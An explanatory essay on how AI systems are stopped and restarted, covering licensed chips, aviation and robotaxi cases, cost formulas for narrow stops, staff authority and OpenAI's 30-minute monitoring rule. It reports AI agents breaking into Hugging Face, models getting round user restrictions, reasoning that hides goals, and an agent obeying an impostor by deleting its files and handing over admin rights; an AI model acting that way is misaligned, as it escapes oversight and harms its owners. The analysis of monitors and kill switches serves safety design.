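In an emergency, a licensed chip can keep running until its licence expires. If licences last 30 days, a chip renewed yesterday will run for another 29 after the authorities decide to stop it. One-hour licences would cut the wait to an hour at most, but a failure of the licensing service lasting just over an hour could shut down every chip that depends on it. Chips sold before the scheme began would need no licence, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers.

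The same processors may serve the shoe shop's agent, a hospital and a group of criminals, and refusing a licence for those processors would cut off all three. Cloud companies could move honest customers to other machines, but only if they had spare ones with valid licences.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected the idea of building kill switches into chips in August 2025. In a company post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. That chip gave the authorities built-in access, and researchers found security flaws in it. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls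 them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to take this position, since Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over alleged security risks in chips it sold in China.

The objection is still serious, because attackers have targeted safety equipment before. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The usual response to such attacks is to protect the controllers better, since a plant without them would be more dangerous. A similar argument could justify licensed chips if their designers could secure them well enough.

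Part of Nvidia's case concerns secret access, which wouldn't apply to a licence that every buyer knew about. Its objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Petrie's many security blocks are meant to prevent an owner from running a chip without a licence. They don't protect against someone taking the licensing service offline or a government refusing renewals for political reasons. Either could shut down many data centres whose operators had done nothing wrong.

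## What a stop breaks, and how to weigh it

Stopping an AI system can itself do harm, and how much depends mainly on what continues without it. Most chatbots can go silent without hurting anyone. A customer asking a shop's chatbot about split shoes, for example, can telephone the shop instead. A chatbot talking to somebody in a crisis is an exception. Stopping a system that helps control an aircraft or a chemical reactor, or treat a patient's infection, can be more dangerous, because the aircraft keeps moving, the reactor keeps producing heat and the infection keeps spreading.

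The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that an aircraft system may stay off after a fault if the crew can still fly and land safely without it. If they can't, the system has to keep working after any single failure. Applied to AI, this test would let the shop switch off its refund tool, because staff can pay refunds on Monday, but it would rule out switching off software that steers a car unless something else can bring the car to the kerb.

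### The switches in the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots can also adjust, or trim, the stabiliser, either electrically with thumb switches or by turning a wheel by hand.

Earlier 737s had two cutout switches. One, labelled "auto", cut off the computer's trim commands, and the other, "main", cut off the pilots' thumb switches. Boeing wired the MAX so that either switch cut all electric trim. Pilots could no longer disable the automatic commands and keep using the electric motor themselves.

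On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. After the second activation the crew used the cutout switches. This interrupted MCAS but left them only the hand-operated wheel to move the stabiliser, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the cockpit transcript, in which both pilots strain to turn the wheel and remark that it isn't working. According to the FAA, the wheel was hard to turn because the stabiliser was far out of position and the aircraft was flying too fast. Near the end, the pilots switched the electric power back on, which also brought back MCAS. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

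A narrow stop is of little use if the written procedure tells people to use the full one. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer, argues in KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* that the old switches would have given the pilots a way out. Boeing replies that the procedure on either type of aircraft was always to use both switches. The FAA confirms that the checklist for the older aircraft required this, so the old wiring would have helped only a crew that departed from the checklist.

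The US National Transportation Safety Board made a different criticism, reported by the aviation news service AIN (2022). The Board argued that the control forces would have stayed manageable even after the cutout if the crew had countered MCAS properly with the thumb switches. On this view, the crew needed to correct the stabiliser's position before cutting the power. That is reasonable advice for a stop, but it is hard to follow when a machine is pushing the nose down and several warnings are going off.

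Commenters asked the FAA to restore the separate switches before the MAX returned to service. The FAA refused because the new software performs the narrow stop automatically. If the aircraft's two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, and the pilots can still use their thumb switches. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can control the aircraft with the control column alone. The automatic stop spares pilots from having to diagnose the fault under pressure, but it works only if comparing the sensors can reveal the fault, and an AI agent often has no second sensor to compare with the first.

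### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the sudden rush of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

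The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though this figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.

Stopping to ask for help is cautious for a single car on a quiet street, but dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Even if all of them had been on duty, 1,500 stalls would have meant more than 20 each. The company declined to tell city officials how many assistants it has per car. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, says some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to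 free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This full stop was probably safer than the many small ones before it, because it gave each car a place to go. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars don't need to request human help at each dark junction.

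### A hospital alert

Finlayson and colleagues (2021) describe a US hospital that switched off its sepsis alert in 2020. Such software warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without the alert, clinicians could still examine patients, order tests and start treatment, but they returned to relying on their own judgement.

Switching off the alert was much safer than halting a ventilator, but it still carried some risk, since an alert that raises many false alarms may still catch a case that everyone else has missed. The fallback would have been weaker if the hospital had cut its night staff because it trusted the software. Managers who want to keep an AI tool easy to switch off therefore have to keep paying for some of the work it appears to replace.

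### Cutting power to data centres

If every other way of stopping a large AI site failed, somebody might order the electricity company to cut the site's power. Two accidents on the US grid suggest what could follow.

The first was on 10 July 2024, when equipment failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. Automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand then dropped off the grid, all of it from data centres, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, the grid reliability regulator. That is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Many of the sites used equipment that counts disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. Most of the lost demand stayed off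 the grid for hours.

When demand falls suddenly, power stations briefly produce too much, so frequency and voltage rise. Frequency reached 60.047 hertz instead of the normal 60 and settled in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7% above its nominal level. Neither rise endangered the grid, but operators had to bring the voltage down.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid in Virginia. PJM, the regional grid operator, says the first disconnections raised the voltage, which caused a second group of sites to disconnect. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the standards allow 30. New federal standards are coming, but rules on how well data centres must ride through such disturbances aren't expected until 2027.

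The grid coped both times, even though operators had no warning. Operators who knew a stop was coming could reduce generation in advance, so a planned cut of the same size should be easier to manage. An emergency order to several large sites at once could be worse, particularly if it set off a second wave, as happened in Virginia. NERC warns that reconnecting large sites too quickly could also cause trouble, so a restart needs to be gradual.

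Losing the grid supply didn't stop the computers, because batteries and generators took over as intended. An order to cut the power would therefore have to cover the backup supply too. If the people at the site will cooperate, it would be better to halt the computing first and let power demand fall gradually.

### Working out which stop is cheaper

When a system's failures cost only money, a manager can compare the harm a stop does with the harm it prevents. One example is a retailer much larger than the shoe shop, with an agent that does the same three jobs. The figures here are invented.

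The agent has started paying false refunds, and repairs will take four hours. Shutting down the whole agent costs £2,000 an hour, while disabling only refunds costs £300 an hour and ends the harm if the fault is confined to refunds. If the fault is wider, it does £40,000 of harm an hour through the other functions until the manager discovers this after 30 minutes and shuts down the whole agent.

| Choice | How the cost arises | Total |
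|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | 4 hours at £2,000 | £8,000 |
| Disable refunds, and the fault is confined | 4 hours at £300 | £1,200 |
| Disable refunds, but the fault is wider | Half an hour at £300, half an hour of harm at £40,000 an hour, then 3.5 hours at £2,000 | £27,150 |

A wrong guess therefore adds £25,950. If p is the chance that the fault is wider, the narrow stop costs £1,200 + £25,950p on average. This is less than the £8,000 cost of the full stop when p is below about 26%. The manager should disable only refunds if more than about 74% sure that the fault is confined to refunds.

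To use other figures, let T be the repair time in hours, d the delay before a wider fault shows, F and N the hourly costs of the full and narrow stops, and H the hourly harm from a wider fault. The narrow stop is cheaper on average when

p < (F − N)T ÷ [Hd + (F − N)(T − d)]

If the wider fault shows within six minutes instead of half an hour, a wrong guess adds only £10,630, and the manager needs to be only about 36% sure. Good monitoring of the functions left running can therefore justify a narrow stop even when the diagnosis is poor. Longer repairs also favour the narrow stop. With a 24-hour repair and the original half-hour delay, the threshold falls to about 32%. If H is less than F − N (£1,700 an hour here), the manager should always try the narrow stop first, because even a wider fault would do less harm than the extra cost of a full stop.

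A third choice is to stop everything for half an hour, test the other functions, and restore them if they are sound. This costs £2,050 if the fault is confined to refunds and £8,000 if it is wider, so disabling only refunds is cheaper only if the manager is more than about 96% sure that the fault is confined. If the tests miss half of all wider faults, that threshold falls to about 92%. A brief full stop looks very good on these numbers, but they hold only if the agent can come back in minutes and interrupting it does no lasting damage, and neither was true of Waymo's cars.

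### What the sum leaves out

The most serious omission is irreversible harm, such as a customer's address emailed to a stalker. It would be wiser to handle this with a separate rule than to put a price on it. Under that rule, the manager would stop everything whenever a wider fault could do irreversible harm and the full stop could not. If a price added £100,000 to the wider fault's damage in its first half hour, the manager would need to be about 95% sure before trying the narrow stop. But the price is arbitrary, and an average treats one unbearable loss like a series of small ones.

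Where stopping the system could also do such harm, as in an aircraft, neither stopping it nor letting it run is a safe default. Designers have to find another way to reach a safe state before the system goes into use, because its operators may have only seconds to decide.

The calculation also counts only the retailer's own costs. When Waymo's cars stalled, the company's accounts included the lost fares but not the risk to the patient waiting for the ambulance. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to consider some disruption to outsiders. A company can do this voluntarily by including customers' and bystanders' losses in F and N as well as in H.

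The manager has to guess p and H during the emergency, and F may change over time. Customers who would wait four hours for an answer may leave for good after two days. The 74% is most useful beforehand, for writing a rule for staff. If small changes to the guesses change the answer, the retailer should probably risk the mistake it could recover from more easily.

### How a fallback changes the sum

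A fallback mainly lowers the cost of a full stop. If human staff and a simple refund rule cut that cost from £2,000 an hour to £800, a four-hour full stop costs £3,200. The manager should then stop everything unless they are more than about 91% sure that the fault is confined. If there is no fallback and the full stop costs £6,000 an hour, the threshold drops to about 43%, and the manager will risk the narrow stop far more often.

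The fallback needs enough capacity to limit the backlog while the agent is off. Suppose the agent handles 120 conversations an hour and the staff can manage 60. After four hours, 240 customers will be waiting, and the queue will still be there when the agent returns. If a fixed rule can settle 40 of the 120 each hour without staff, only 80 customers will be waiting after four hours. An online form that records a claim and promises an answer by the next day would further reduce the immediate load on staff.

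Waymo's remote assistants could answer occasional questions but not questions from much of the fleet at once. The event that makes a fallback necessary often increases the demand for it, so designers should plan for the busiest hour. They also need to give the system something safe to do when no person is free, such as parking the car or holding a refund in a queue.

A fallback can also fail when it is needed. The hand wheel in the 737 MAX didn't depend on the electric motor, but the Ethiopian crew couldn't turn it at the speed they were flying. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA measured the strength of a range of men and women and tested the wheel in flight, with the stabiliser further out of position than any fault in the new software could put it. The retailer's equivalent is to test whether staff can pay refunds by hand on the busiest day of the year, with the agent's order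 search switched off.

### Depending on one provider

A business may also lose its AI system to a stop that someone else orders. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, one of which it had released to the public three days earlier. Perez records that access returned in stages and that the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Few companies can have come to depend on a three-day-old model, but a 19-day interruption to an established one would have been far worse, and a fallback meant to last a weekend would not have been enough.

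Gartner's *First Take*, a note for people who plan large companies' computer systems, warns that an agent tied directly to one provider's model stops working as soon as that model goes offline. The work could also halt if the provider only slows the model down or removes a tool. Gartner recommends putting a layer of software between the agent and the model so a company can switch to another provider's model or one on its own servers.

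In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to start by listing where they use AI, which providers each use relies on, and what data and systems are connected to it. He also recommends a fallback for the most important processes. He thinks smaller companies are at greater risk because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Gary Barlet of Illumio, also quoted in the article, advises against relying on one provider more than necessary. Both men work for security companies, which benefit when customers worry about these risks, but their advice is sensible. The shoe shop's list should include software it rents, since the firm that supplies its chat program may have chosen the model without telling the shop.

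A second model may interpret the shop's refund instructions differently from the first, or format its requests in a way that the program rejects. Staff should run the same test conversations on both models and repeat them whenever either model changes. The shop could start by letting the second model answer questions about sizes and delivery, while people handle refunds until they have reason to trust the model with them.

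Two providers can also fail together if they rent servers from the same cloud company or if one government restricts both. In the same month as Anthropic's withdrawal, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model at the US government's request. Its customers lost nothing they already had, but the request shows that one government can press two leading providers at about the same time. If a popular model disappears, thousands of businesses may also switch to the same alternative within an hour and overload it. A model on the shop's own computers avoids these problems, though it will probably be less capable and somebody has to maintain it.

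Automatic switching to a second model can undo a stop, so the shop should keep its own stop setting in the layer between the program and the models, and the program should check it before calling any model. If the manager has ordered a stop, the program should send customers to staff instead of to the second model.

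## Who inside the organisation may stop the system, and who may restart it

So far the shoe shop's manager has made every decision about stopping the agent, but the agent also runs overnight, when the manager is not working. If false refunds start at two in the morning, the only person on shift may be a support worker who joined last month. Should that person be able to turn off refunds, shut down the whole agent, or only leave a message?

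The law largely leaves organisations to decide who may stop or restart a system. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a way to stop them, but, as Perez points out, it doesn't specify who may order a stop or on what evidence.

An organisation can let anyone who sees the danger stop the system, which is quick and doesn't depend on reaching the right person. It can reserve the decision for a few named people, who know what the stop will break and can be held accountable for it. Or it can have software stop the system when a measurement crosses a limit, which works at any hour and avoids hesitation. Most organisations will probably need a combination of these.

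### Anyone who sees the danger

After the accident at Davis station in February 2026, the transit authority reminded the public that anyone may press the red button at the top or bottom of an escalator, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. So the riders who passed the trapped man for more than twenty minutes already had permission to stop it. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, Perez reports, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. The riders may not have noticed the button, or may have assumed someone else was dealing with the problem. Experts and the man's family have also asked why the authority's staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026).

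Two other accidents went better. In July the same escalator caught a second rider, and the person ahead pressed the stop button within about two minutes. The rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The authority had run a campaign about the buttons since the first accident, although local riders had probably learned the same thing from news of the death. At a Washington Metro station, the manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after someone fell, according to *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report from WMSC, the metro's safety regulator. Responding to accidents was presumably part of the manager's job.

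These are only three cases, but they suggest that people need to know about a stop, and preferably feel responsible for using it, before an emergency begins. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach an escalator.

Letting anyone press an emergency stop also leads to misuse. An escalator's emergency stop is abrupt, so a prank can injure people. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for this reason, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Perez cites a British train operator that counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, with more than 4,100 minutes of delay. London's railway byelaws penalise people who stop an escalator without an emergency, but it can be hard to find the culprit when everyone in the station may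 press the button.

People near an AI agent are often worse placed than those riders to know when to stop it, because they can't see the hazard. A customer who gets a refund by mistake may be pleased and not realise anything is wrong. And if any customer could shut down the agent, one person could close the shop's main service channel every evening for fun. The only controls customers should have are ending their own conversations and reaching a person.

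The argument for letting anyone press the stop button is much stronger when an agent controls physical equipment. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. Perez proposes that the law require such equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge.

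### A few named people

The main reason to restrict who may stop a system is that stopping it can do harm if the person doesn't know what depends on it. In July 2013 a parked oil train caught fire near Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters shut off the locomotive's fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. This left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

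Stopping a refinery carelessly is similarly dangerous, so US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". But the worker who first sees a leak may not be one of them, and federal law gives that worker only a right to refuse work that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California wrote a rule for petroleum refineries that gives both people a role in shutdowns. As Perez explains, the employer must guarantee any employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard in the process, and guarantee the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

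The shoe shop could use the same division for its widest stops. Anyone on the staff could recommend shutting down the agent, and the manager on duty would have to decide. This only works if the manager answers. On modern trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but doesn't apply the brakes, because passengers can leave more safely at a platform. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that it had. A support worker who recommends a stop should therefore get an immediate reply that names the person deciding and gives a deadline. If the deadline passes without a decision, the support worker should be able to order the stop alone.

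Expertise doesn't guarantee a decision to stop either. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing and try again if the approach is unstable. Pilots have the training and authority to do this, yet a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others presumably ended in a safe landing, which would have taught the pilots that carrying on usually works. A manager who has ignored ten reports of odd refunds without consequence may ignore the eleventh too.

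EU rules for algorithmic trading also address the risk that the people who run a system may profit from keeping it on. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. At Knight Capital, senior staff could see the positions building up but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

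The regulation requires a firm's compliance staff to have, at all times, either direct access to the kill functionality or direct contact with the people who have it. They must also have a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The kill functionality cancels orders that are still waiting but doesn't reverse completed trades. The firm has to stop the algorithm separately, or the algorithm may send more orders.

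The shop has no compliance department, but the bookkeeper could fill a similar role. The bookkeeper sees the refunds, has no sales target, and could be allowed to turn refunds off without asking the manager.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The study used 80 incidents to develop its questions, then applied them to the other 1,400. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of these. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%). The other 241 ended as follows.

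| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 |

The built-in stop, which is what people usually mean by a "kill switch", was the rarest of the five. More than half of the stops came from public authorities, courts, or platform and cloud companies. That suggests organisations don't often stop their own systems while harm is occurring, though in some of the 972 cases they had little chance to. A withdrawal after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop in the study. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the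 case still counts as having no stop.

Perez also asked whether a stop would have been possible. In 632 of the 972 cases it was possible in principle, but the technology or the legal authority was missing. In the other 340, a stop was available and nobody used it. Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have activated it, including by invoking a legal power. These 340 cases therefore may not all resemble the Davis escalator, where an employee was standing next to a button, and the number doesn't measure how often an organisation's own staff failed to act.

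Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first sorting. Each read the database's summary of an incident and up to eight news reports, without seeing the other's answers. In about 80% of cases they agreed on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% did they agree on whether a stop had been possible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here, but the figure of 340 clearly depends on a difficult judgement.

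Perez settled disagreements using rules fixed before the full set of cases was resolved, and personally decided those involving agents or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult or important cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five. These changes show that two models from rival companies can make the same mistake, but they don't give an error rate for the whole study.

A larger weakness is that the database contains only reported incidents, and a night worker who turns off a faulty agent before it does any harm is unlikely to make the news. So the true share of faults that people stop could be much higher than 20%. The study also contains little about agents like the shop's. Among the incidents involving agents, 35 lacked a stop that was possible, and in 30 of them the missing part was technical. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved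 software agents.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI adopted its new monitoring procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators that use more computing power. They examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can read, and the whole sequence of events.
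3. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring brings concerning activity to light.
4. A likely breach of a critical security boundary sets off the 30-minute rule. The company expects the alerted teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The procedure applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during reinforcement-learning training and during evaluations in which they can use tools. On 7 August, OpenAI extended the monitoring to cover its more capable Astra model whenever it is used with tools.

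The last step in OpenAI's rule requires the activity to pause until someone shows that it is harmless, whereas a system usually stays on until someone shows that it is dangerous. Conflicting evidence or a disagreement between teams therefore leads to a pause. The step also makes a pause easier to order. An engineer who halts an expensive training run on a hunch may have to defend that judgement if the hunch is wrong, but one who halts it because 30 minutes have passed has only followed the procedure.

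Railways used a similar default in the nineteenth century. Staff clipped small explosive charges to the rails to warn drivers of an obstruction ahead. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez quotes, required a driver who heard one go off to stop and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

OpenAI's rule has some weaknesses. The alert and the decision could together take about an hour, far too slow for an agent that can do serious damage in minutes. The investigators also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Forlini notes that research, including some by Anthropic scientists, has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's goals accurately. Most importantly, people still have to carry out the pause. In September they took about two and a half hours to do so after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, because they had expected the run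 to stop automatically.

A timer could fix that last problem. If nobody cleared the alarm within 30 minutes, the software would automatically pause the run. OpenAI has stated a more ambitious goal, quoted by Axios, of fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. This seems right for the fastest and worst harms, because even a well-trained person would be too slow. But it removes the chance to catch a false alarm before the stop, so the company needs to know how often its monitoring is wrong, and its August post gives no figure for this.

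### What false alarms cost

Suppose the shop adopts the 30-minute rule and its monitor catches four real faults a year. Under the rule, the system stops five hours earlier each time than it would if staff discussed it first. Each of those hours prevents £600 in false refunds but loses £150 in sales, so the rule saves £2,250 per fault, or £9,000 a year.

Each false alarm that staff can't clear within half an hour pauses the agent for two hours and costs £300. The shop can afford 30 of these pauses a year before the rule costs more than it saves. If staff clear four out of five false alarms in time, the shop can afford about 150 false alarms a year, or roughly three a week. With one false alarm a day, the pauses would cost £21,900 a year, and only about 1% of alarms would be real.

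The effect on staff could be worse than the financial cost. Someone who has cleared a hundred false alarms may start clearing them without checking the cause. In 2014, operators at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, received several high-pressure alarms. They blamed liquid collecting in a pipe, a common and long-standing problem, but the cause was a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers. Perez cites the case as a reminder that an alarm doesn't help if people misread it.

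Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its system uses roughly 20% as much as the model activity it monitors, although this varies a lot.

False alarms do much less harm when the stop is small and easy to reverse. In a post about models that work on long tasks, OpenAI describes a monitor that looks for signs that a model is getting round a user's restriction. The monitor can pause that one session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, OpenAI lets the user continue, so the mistake delays one person by a few minutes. The shop could likewise let its monitor freeze a single refund, even if half the alarms were wrong, but require much stronger evidence before software shut down the whole agent.

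### Keeping impostors out without slowing the stop

In *Agents of Chaos*, published by Shapira and colleagues in 2026, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. Perez recounts that the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. It had identified its owner mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation.

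If the stranger had only been able to stop the agent, its real owner could have turned it back on. The lasting damage came from the other orders. A stop command should therefore be unable to do anything else, such as delete files, change passwords or transfer control. The shop could then let more people use it, because an impostor could interrupt the agent but couldn't take it over.

The stop also has to work separately from the agent. Perez argues that the agent shouldn't be able to judge whether a valid command applies to it or disable the mechanism that carries out the command. The shop therefore needs a control page or telephone line that the agent can't reach, with passwords stored where it can't read them. Ordinary software should check who is giving the order and whether that person may give it.

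The equipment behind the stop button needs protecting as well as the button. Triton, the malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the plant's safety controllers. An organisation has to consider both an attacker who triggers a stop to cause disruption and one who quietly disables the stop so that it fails in an emergency. A disabled stop may go unnoticed for much longer. If people can change the stop's settings through the same accounts they use for everyday work, one stolen password could be enough for an attacker to disable it.

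Security checks take time, so the shop should do most of them in advance. Staff could log in to the control page at the start of a shift, on a phone the shop has registered, so that stopping the agent in an emergency takes one press. The shop should also have a way to stop the agent if the login service is down, such as a sealed code in the office safe.

The shop can also give each person no more stopping power than their role requires.

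| Who or what gives the order | What it may stop alone |
|---|---|
| A customer | Their own conversation |
| The monitor | One refund or one conversation |
| Any member of staff | All refunds by the agent |
| The duty manager | The whole agent |
| Any two of four senior staff, acting together | Every credential the shop has with the payment company |

The new support worker can therefore act at two in the morning without being able to close the shop. The stop in the last row would also end ordinary card sales, so a malicious or mistaken order could do a lot of harm. Requiring two people to approve it makes this less likely but could delay a necessary stop. Suppose each senior employee answers within five minutes 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the shop names two specific people, both will answer in time only 81% of the time. If any two of the four will do, the chance is above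 99%. The chance will be lower at night, when they may all be asleep, so the duty manager should shut down the agent while waiting for them.

The system should record who ordered each stop, when, how much it covered and what evidence they had. Without such a record, it can be hard to establish who was responsible, as with escalators. Perez notes that open access to an escalator's stop button can make responsibility impossible to trace, and in a 1997 Maryland case the court refused to infer from an accident alone that the escalator's operator had been negligent.

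Someone should then review the stop within a few days to find misuse and bad alarms, and staff need to know that an honest mistake won't count against them. Legal scholars call a person a "liability sponge" if they supervise an automated system and take the blame when it fails, without having had real control over it. A support worker who fears becoming one will wait for the manager. Laws in California and Connecticut protect some safety staff at the largest AI developers from retaliation when they report a catastrophic risk. Protection for reporting may not reassure an employee deciding whether to stop the system, so the organisation should promise in writing not to penalise honest mistakes.

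### Who may turn it back on

Restarting a system should require more checks than stopping it. The person who stops it often has little information and only minutes to decide, but by the restart there is usually more evidence and less danger in waiting. Pressure to restart also grows during the stop, because staff see falling sales and customer complaints but no longer see the harm that led to it. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July 2026, two days after finding an intruder and fixing part of the problem, and its agents were soon back on the internet.

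A manager who considers only money can justify a rather reckless restart. The shop loses £150 for every hour the agent is off. If a remaining fault would cost £600 an hour, restarting loses less money on average whenever the chance of that fault is below 25%. Taking that risk may be tolerable when the fault affects refunds that the shop can recover, but it would be irresponsible if the agent had been sending customers' addresses to strangers.

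Making restart difficult also has drawbacks. A manager who knows that a stop will lead to a week of meetings and three signatures will be slower to order one, which can undo the benefit of making the stop easy to use. A difficult restart makes every false alarm more disruptive and prolongs the harm to anyone who depends on the system.

The effort needed to restart the agent should probably depend on what staff find. If they can show that the alarm was false, for example because a refund total was miscounted, the duty manager should be able to restart the agent at once, with a note of the reason. If there was a real problem, such as the theft of customer records, or if nobody can tell, someone should have to show that the danger has gone before the agent is restarted.

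Proof that a system is safe to restart doesn't have to include a complete explanation of the failure. In January 2013, for example, US regulators grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery incidents. Perez notes that the order allowed flights to resume once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. It set no return date and didn't require the accident investigation to finish first.

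Who decides on a restart also matters. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. That is reasonable if the user would bear the loss, but a user who wants the work finished is badly placed to judge a risk to somebody else. California's proposed PAUSE Act, which never became law, would have required a companion chatbot to automatically stop replying if a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could not have resumed until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. Perez objects that this decision would have stayed inside the firm, since the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator.

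For the shop, one person should repair the agent and another should approve its return. The bookkeeper might be a better choice for the second role than the sales manager. The restart should depend on these conditions:

- Staff know the cause and have corrected it, or every function that could have produced the harm stays off.
- The case that exposed the fault no longer does so when staff repeat it enough times on a copy of the agent.
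- Staff have cancelled old jobs that could run on restart and replaced any credential that somebody may have stolen.
- The monitor can now detect the same fault, and the stop still works.
- The fallback has enough people to take over again if the restart fails.
- The person approving the restart has recorded the evidence and the name of whoever will watch the agent afterwards.

The agent can then return in stages, with refunds last and limited to ten an hour for the first day. OpenAI did something similar after July. It first restored a more limited way for models to run code, then decided which workloads could safely resume, one at a time. Its largest paused training run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

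Some functions may never qualify for a restart. If staff can't find out why the agent paid false refunds, and can't limit the losses to an amount the shop is willing to bear, people should keep handling refunds while the agent goes back to answering questions about shoes.

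## When a supplier or a government can order the stop

The shoe shop can choose which of its staff may stop the agent, but it doesn't control whether the model behind the agent stays available. The provider can withdraw the model, and a government can force the provider to do so, possibly before anyone tells the shop.

In June 2026, a US government order to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 led the supplier, Anthropic, to withdraw both models from everyone.

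### One day in June

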